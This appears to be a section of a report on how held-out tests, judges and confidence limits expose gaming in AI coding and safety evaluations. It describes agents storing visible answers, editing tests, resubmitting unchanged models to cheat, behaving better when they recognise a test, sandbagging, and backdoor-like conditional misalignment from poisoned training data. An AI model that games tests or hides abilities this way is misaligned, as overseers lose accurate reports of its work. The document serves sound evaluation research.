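The gap in *SpecBench* includes every failure on the hidden tests, while Chen and colleagues count only shortcuts that a judge can identify in the code. An agent can become both better at honest work and more prone to taking shortcuts.

Suppose a weaker agent stores the visible answers in 1% of its runs and a stronger one does so in 5%. Such a run passes every visible test and no hidden ones. In honest runs, both agents pass the whole visible suite, but the weaker one fails 40% of the hidden tests and the stronger one fails 15%. The average gaps are:

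weaker agent: 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 100 = about 41 points

stronger agent: 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 100 = about 19 points

The stronger agent games the tests five times as often, yet its average gap is less than half as large.

The opportunity to take a shortcut also matters. In AgentPressureBench, the answers are in a file that the agent has to open anyway, and honest work seldom reaches the perfect score that would satisfy the user. In *SpecBench*, a capable agent can pass the visible tests by building the features, so it has less reason to look for a shortcut. Storing the answers also took Codex thousands of lines.

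The same kind of shortcut can produce a small gap or a large one, so the size of the gap does not measure how serious the shortcut is. In AgentPressureBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers in a Russian text task and scored 100% on the public set and 97% on the private set. Its program could also do the task without the copied answers, and a gap tolerance of 5 points would have accepted the run. Claude Opus 4.6 also copied the public answers, in a task on reading old Japanese characters, and scored 100% on the public set and 0% on the private set.

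Exploitation depends on training as well as capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares sibling models that were trained differently, and *SpecBench* summarises its result as a rise in exploits from 0.6% to 13.9% after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results. Training may also reduce exploitation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. That conclusion may not extend to other tasks, because the rate of exploitation depends so much on the opportunity to exploit. In the tests by Prasad and colleagues, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the seven agents, at 76.1%.

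### Hidden tests compared with a judge

If a tester cannot identify gaming from the gap, they can have someone read the code. *EvilGenie* compares hidden tests with a language model judge, which reads the problem and the finished program and decides whether the program is an honest attempt. The agents worked on 154 programming contest problems in folders where they could open and edit the test files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten.

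Across three agents, 14 programs passed all their visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers found that only half of these programs were reward hacks. Three others used a rule of thumb that did not solve the problem in general. The remaining four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case.

The results for Codex and Claude Code allow a direct comparison with GPT-5 as the judge. The tables of outcomes show 11 hacks among these agents' 308 programs, although the caption to the judges' results says 12:

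| Method | Hacks found | Hacks missed | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes visible tests, fails a hidden test | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 9 | 2 | 3 |

The hidden tests missed five hacks, two because the programs passed every test and three because the programs failed even some visible tests. The judge missed two hacks and raised three false alarms. Both misses and two of the false alarms came from nine problems whose tests rejected correct answers or contradicted the instructions. *EvilGenie* concludes that the hidden tests added very little to the judge.

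The comparison is rough because it includes only 11 hacks. It also favours the judges somewhat, because the reviewers mainly examined programs that a judge or another check had flagged. A program with a hack that every method missed would probably have counted as honest.

Judges also do worse on larger programs. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), judge models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short contest problems but only 42–65% on tasks with many files. In one case, the judge accepted an agent's claim that it had kept an old behaviour for compatibility, although the task was to replace that behaviour. Hidden tests are therefore likely to add more to a judge in large projects than they did in *EvilGenie*. A judge that struggles with those tasks will not reliably check a 50,000-line compiler, but a hidden test can still show that the compiler gives the wrong output.

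*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) confirms a hack only if the code contains a listed trick and the program passes a weak checker but fails a strict one. Either sign alone could mislead, because the trick may have had no effect and the strict checker may have failed the program for another reason. This rule gives few false alarms but misses any trick not on the list of known tricks.

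Some papers treat an attempt to cheat separately from its effect on the score. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, records both whether a hack was present and whether it could have changed the score. For example, an agent may weaken a test file that the tester later replaces, so the edit cannot affect the score. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as hacking, even if the agent's final answer is correct.

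The definition a tester needs depends on the decision. A tester deciding whether to accept one program can rely mainly on its score on the hidden tests, since a program that ignores the specification is unacceptable whether the agent cheated or failed. But before giving an agent work that nobody will check, the tester needs to know whether it has tried to cheat, even if the attempts had no effect.

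### Tests that an honest program should fail

Zhong and colleagues avoid having to interpret a gap between the two scores by making the visible tests wrong. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed a test so that it contradicted the written instructions. One version altered a single expected result, and the other added a second check that conflicted with the first. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was faulty. A program that follows the instructions fails the changed test, so any pass implies a shortcut, and the tester needs neither held-out tests nor a judge.

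GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting checks. It passed only 2.9% of the short LiveCodeBench problems with one altered result. Stronger models generally cheated more, as in AgentPressureBench, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

The two studies that look at task difficulty disagree about its effect on cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* found that more models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. The second result makes sense if an agent has to understand a task before it can get round the faulty test, since it may never understand a hard task well enough to do so.

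Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks, evidently because visible tests help with honest work. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores. The agents could no longer change the tests, but they could still write programs that recognised the test cases and treated them specially. Letting the agents report a faulty task and stop also greatly reduced cheating by some models. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting checks fell from 54% to 9%.

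The pass mark on such tasks is a maximum instead of a minimum, and the ideal score is zero. If a model passes none of the 349 altered SWE-bench tasks, we can be 95% confident that its true cheating rate on tasks of this kind is below about 0.9%. Requiring exactly zero would be slightly too strict, because a few agents passed without seeing the tests, and most of them seem to have done so by writing programs flexible enough to satisfy unexpected checks. The team confirmed that the original solution failed each altered SWE-bench test, but it had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tests in the same way.

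These rates do not show how often an agent cheats on ordinary work, where an honest solution exists. *EvilGenie* also objects that many of the shortcuts corrected a faulty test, which a developer might welcome unless they had told the agent to leave the tests alone. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants shortcuts in test environments, so that a program can record whether the agent uses one. As with the tasks by Prasad and colleagues, this method detects only the shortcuts that somebody thought to plant.

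## Safety tests with hidden prompts and unseen scenarios

Many safety tests count failures. The tester asks a chatbot for help with a crime, or gives an agent an opportunity to deceive its user, and records how often the system helps or deceives. The pass mark is therefore a maximum, as it is for the altered coding tasks that an honest program should fail, and it is usually close to zero.

A gap in percentage points is a loose measure for ARC scores near 100% and a poor guide at failure rates this low. A system that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the public prompts and 2% of the held-out ones has a gap of only 1.9 points, but it fails 20 times as often on prompts its developers have not seen. The ratio of the two failure rates is more informative, as long as both sets are large enough to produce more than a few failures.

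### How much a clean result shows

A system with a true failure rate of p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If failures do occur, the limit is higher:

| Independent cases | Highest plausible rate after no failures | After one failure | After three failures |
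|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 0.04% | 0.065% |

A system that never fails in 100 test cases may still fail 3% of the time. If a chatbot receives a million requests of the tested kind, it could give up to 30,000 harmful answers. After 12,000 test cases without a failure, that upper limit falls to 250.

The number of cases also determines which pass marks make sense. On 100 cases, a mark of "at most 0.1%" means no failures, and a system with a true failure rate of 1% meets it 37% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. Once the mark is zero failures, the tester can make the hidden test stricter only by adding hidden cases, not by changing the mark as Ahamie does with 0.85 and 0.80.

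### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is large enough to support claims about rates this low. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and bad medical or legal advice. Some prompts ask for harmful material outright, and others use a simple trick, such as saying that the user is a safety researcher.

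Developers use the practice set to find and fix problems. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for the published grade. A group of AI models classifies each response as violating or not, and the share of violating responses determines the grade. The last column of the table assumes a reference rate of 2%, or 240 violating responses:

| Grade | Requirement | Violating responses out of 12,000 |
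|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Above 0.5 and below 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 and below 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

MLCommons bases the reference on the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the worse of their two results, so at least two such models always earn Good or better.

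Only the top grade has a fixed mark. The others become harder to earn as small open models improve. A system with 300 violating responses is Good against a reference of 240, but the same system drops to Fair if the reference falls to 120. These relative grades help buyers compare a product with what else is available, but a grade of "Good" doesn't show whether the product meets a buyer's requirement for a failure rate below 1%.

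The mark for Excellent has no margin for sampling error. A system with a true violation rate of exactly 0.1% gives 12 or fewer violating responses about 58% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%, MLCommons could allow only six. The grades for single hazards are less certain, because each depends on 1,000 prompts. A system can then give one violating response and still be graded Excellent, and a system with three times the permitted rate gets that grade about 20% of the time.

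These figures treat the prompts as independent, but MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of a single original. If 12,000 prompts came from 3,000 originals, and a system always handled the four variants of each original alike, a test with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, four times the limit in the table.

### Errors by the evaluator

Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the evaluator the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the evaluator to let few harmful responses through, so it flags many harmless ones. If it flagged 2% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail 2% of the time and could not earn a rating of Excellent.

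Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right to argue that the relative grades suffer much less because the reference models' scores contain the same error. A shared error also makes different systems look more alike. If a system's true rate is 6% and the reference's is 2%, the system should get Poor. With the extra flags, the measured rates are about 7.9% and 4.0%, a ratio of about 2, so it gets Fair. A system with a true rate of 1% should get Very Good, but its measured rate is about 3.0%, three quarters of the reference rate, so it gets Good.

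### Practice and official scores

MLCommons split the prompts at random, so neither set should be systematically harder. At a failure rate of about 1%, chance alone can produce a gap of up to roughly 0.25 percentage points between two sets of this size. A system that failed on 1% of the practice prompts and 1.5% of the official ones would show a gap too large to attribute to chance, though sets of 100 or 200 cases would be too small to detect it.

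MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide for developers, says that the online practice test gives a very close approximation to the official one. But neither the guide nor the technical paper gives practice and official scores for the same system, so outsiders can't check this or see whether any developer has overfitted. MLCommons also doesn't let developers publish practice results under its name. This stops companies from presenting a practice score as a grade, but it also keeps the public from seeing the gaps between practice and official scores. MLCommons could publish those gaps itself without revealing any prompts.

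In the offline practice test, developers use an openly available evaluator such as Llama Guard, while the online practice test uses MLCommons' private one. A gap between offline practice results and the official grade could come entirely from the change of evaluator.

MLCommons keeps its evaluator secret along with the held-out prompts, because a developer with a copy could use it to filter a system's answers and get a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar precaution. The researchers trained some models on scores from GPT-5 mini and graded them with Qwen 3 32B, and did the reverse for others, so that a model could not succeed just by learning one grader's quirks.

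MLCommons has publicly released 1,200 prompts. The technical paper and MLCommons' release announcement both place them in the practice set, but the guide calls them a sample of the official test, which would mean that part of the official test is public. Like *NitiBench+*, AILuminate has reserve prompts, which MLCommons can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

Some ways of gaming the test would not produce a gap between the two scores. A developer could make a system refuse every question that touches on the 12 hazards. Its failure rate would drop equally on both sets, just as familiarity with ARC puzzles can raise both ARC scores. MLCommons discourages such tuning and can exclude a system for it. A second test of harmless questions, with a pass mark for useful answers, would detect much of this tuning without having to prove what the developer did.

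Even an excellent grade applies only to prompts like those in the test. PRISM Eval, a company that took part in the project, used a program to rewrite its prompts in response to a model's answers. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Neither AILuminate set includes attacks that adapt like this.

### A double-blind test

MLCommons grades a commercial model by sending the official prompts to the service that runs it, so the prompts can leak in the same way as ARC Prize's semi-private tasks.

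In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a technical safeguard that hides the evaluators' prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and a competitor could copy them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined and AVERI, which tests a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a sealed computing environment. Cryptographic checks let both sides verify that the prompts and weights stay hidden.

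The arrangement prevents the leak that makes a held-out set only semi-private. This matters most for tests whose contents are dangerous, such as a government's questions about cyberattacks, which the government may not want any company to have. The environment runs on Google's cloud, so the evaluators still depend on technology from the company they are testing, but the cryptographic evidence means they have to take less on trust.

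Hiding the prompts does not stop developers from tuning to the scores they get back, as Kaggle entrants can, or from training on similar public prompts. The announcement gives no scores, so it does not show whether earlier, less protected tests produced inflated scores.

### Automated researchers and unseen benchmarks

A developer who finds a safety problem usually trains the model on examples of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents as the developers and tested whether this training also helps in situations the examples did not cover.

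The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page). For each one, the agents worked against three to five visible benchmarks. They knew the names of these benchmarks and saw a score after each attempt, but never saw the test questions. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

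share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent that improved some benchmarks but not all of them scored zero.

Each behaviour also had a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw or learned the name of. It had to test the same cause of the behaviour in a different setting, so that a failure would mean the fix was too narrow, not that the benchmark was unrelated. Some held-out settings were much less familiar than others. The prompt injection test switched to agents that use tools, while the power-seeking test used a new group of games from the same collection as the visible ones.

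According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement on the visible benchmarks. On the held-out benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. If the methods had no effect there, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The result is good evidence that some of the benefit carried over, but not of how much, because even a small improvement counts as beating the untrained model.

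The visible tests had to be varied for improvements to carry over to unseen ones. When a team of agents worked against a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement there, but 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model became worse. The result was similar for three teams that each worked against a single benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

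Some of those methods raised the score by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed it. One model answered only about 6% of harmless requests. A pass mark based only on the safety score would have favoured models that refused too many harmless requests.

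*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that safety training made a model safer even in whole categories of harm that were held out of the training. But the ranking of training methods could change on less familiar tests, so the best method on the visible cases may not be the best elsewhere. The paper's statistical tests count five answers to the same prompt as five separate trials, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

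### How high to climb on the visible benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the tested model over several turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. For two behaviours, they audited methods from different points on the visible leaderboard:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
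|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the difference between the middle and top methods is well within the margin of error. A very high visible pass mark would have kept the agents working for little or no gain in unseen scenarios. Chen, Wen and Kirchner are cautious about this finding because they audited only four methods for each behaviour and the small models may have reached their limit.

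They used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running the main Petri audits and the tests on larger models. Because the benchmark had already influenced that choice, they treated Petri as the final test.

One of their best-known results lacks this protection. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and achieved 65% of the possible improvement, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents optimized directly for Petri scores, so the 65% is a score on the visible test and doesn't show how the model would do on a different one.

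The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One such retry reached the top three on its leaderboard. The team detected the cheating by reading the agents' reasoning, which is easier than inferring it from a gap between public and held-out scores.

### Failures close to the training data

Held-out scenarios usually differ from the training data, but some failures appear only in situations that resemble that data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. When they then asked the model eight general questions 100 times each, it gave no misaligned answers.

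If those 800 answers were independent cases, the rate of misaligned answers would probably be below the 3/n limit of 0.4%. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%. The limit did not apply to the changed remark because the 800 answers were to only eight questions, none of which mentioned fish or the sea.

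A second experiment used training data in which a model writes insecure code without warning the user. When this data made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. Further training on harmless conversations did not remove the problem, even with 10,000 examples.

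A safety test should therefore include some cases that resemble the training data, especially any part that may have contained bad behaviour. This is hard for outside testers, who rarely know what the developer trained on. In a double-blind test, the evaluators would not know which cues to include unless the developer described its training data to them.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves better under test can do well on trained and held-out scenarios alike, so the gap between them gives no warning. If the model recognises a share a of the scenarios, the measured failure rate is:

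measured rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 96% of the scenarios in both the public and held-out sets, it fails 0.4% of the time in each, so the gap is zero. In ordinary use, where nothing would suggest a test, it could misbehave 10% of the time.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained its models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, then measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations unlike the training scenarios. The rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

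The models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, so the large fall in covert actions in unfamiliar scenarios is weaker evidence that the training worked than it would normally be. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, and they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. Adding more unseen scenarios would not settle the question if the models recognised those as tests too.

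Testers can check a model's reasoning for signs of test awareness. In their experiments on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any training method that increased how often a model mentioned being tested. This check is useful but incomplete, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes the same point and advises evaluators to report any awareness they observe alongside the score. It considers measuring unspoken awareness an open research problem.

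A more direct approach is to run the same scenario in two forms, one obviously artificial and one that closely resembles real use. If the model fails more often in the realistic form, its score on the artificial one overstated its safety. If the failure rates are the same, that is better evidence that the score will hold in real use than a small gap between trained and unseen scenarios is, though the model may have recognised both forms as tests.

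### When a low score is the reassuring one

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack on its own. The pass mark is again a maximum, but here the safe result is for the model to fail the task. If the limit is a 20% success rate and there are 100 independent held-out tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that the model's true rate is below the limit only if it succeeds on at most 13. The same calculation, with successes and failures swapped, gave the 87 passes that a product needed to show a rate above 80%.

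A low score may also mean that the tester didn't get the model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators therefore try different prompts, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published guidelines for this. They recommend that evaluators improve the agent on a development set and then measure it on a separate test set. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses, because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

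Suppose the agent succeeds on 40% of the development tasks and 15% of the test tasks, and the limit is 20%. The 15% may understate the model's ability, whereas on an ordinary benchmark the tester would report it and regard the 40% as inflated. The evaluators may have fitted the agent so closely to the development tasks that it does worse on others, and a different team might get a higher score from the same model. METR advises evaluators who suspect this to try a less closely fitted agent as well. If that agent scores 25% on the test tasks, the model exceeds the limit.

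A lower score on the public tasks than on the held-out ones is also a warning. A developer who wants a low score on a safety test could train the model to fail the known tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. On an ordinary benchmark, the same gap might suggest that the held-out tasks were easier or had leaked.

METR's guidelines allow evaluators to correct some failures on the test set. If the agent refuses a task on ethical grounds or crashes because of a software fault, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. This is sensible in a test for dangerous capabilities because someone who stole the model could easily fix such problems, though it would be cheating on a coding benchmark. Evaluators don't correct failures of reasoning or knowledge that they couldn't fix on the development set.

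Contamination also makes a model look more dangerous than it is when the model has memorised a solution. This errs on the side of caution, but a developer could use memorisation as an excuse to discard an alarming result. METR asks for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a known solution, before evaluators exclude a task on which the model did well.

Current guidance still separates the sets. The International Network's guide adds a third, exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which evaluators can inspect by hand before tuning begins. It also recommends that they record every setting they tried and discarded. The guide covers automated tests in general and leaves tests of agents largely to other documents.

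Its suggested split can leave few cases for the final measurement. An evaluator who has 200 dangerous tasks and keeps 25% for the end has only 50. A model that fails all 50 could still succeed about 6% of the time, which may be too often for a serious cyberattack that an attacker can attempt repeatedly. Holding back a larger share and tuning on fewer tasks makes sense for such tests.

These calculations assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities might underperform on purpose, and it would do so on both the public and held-out sets. METR suggests checking the evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators cannot bring out that ability without the password, they have little reason to trust a low score from a model that may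 be underperforming on purpose.
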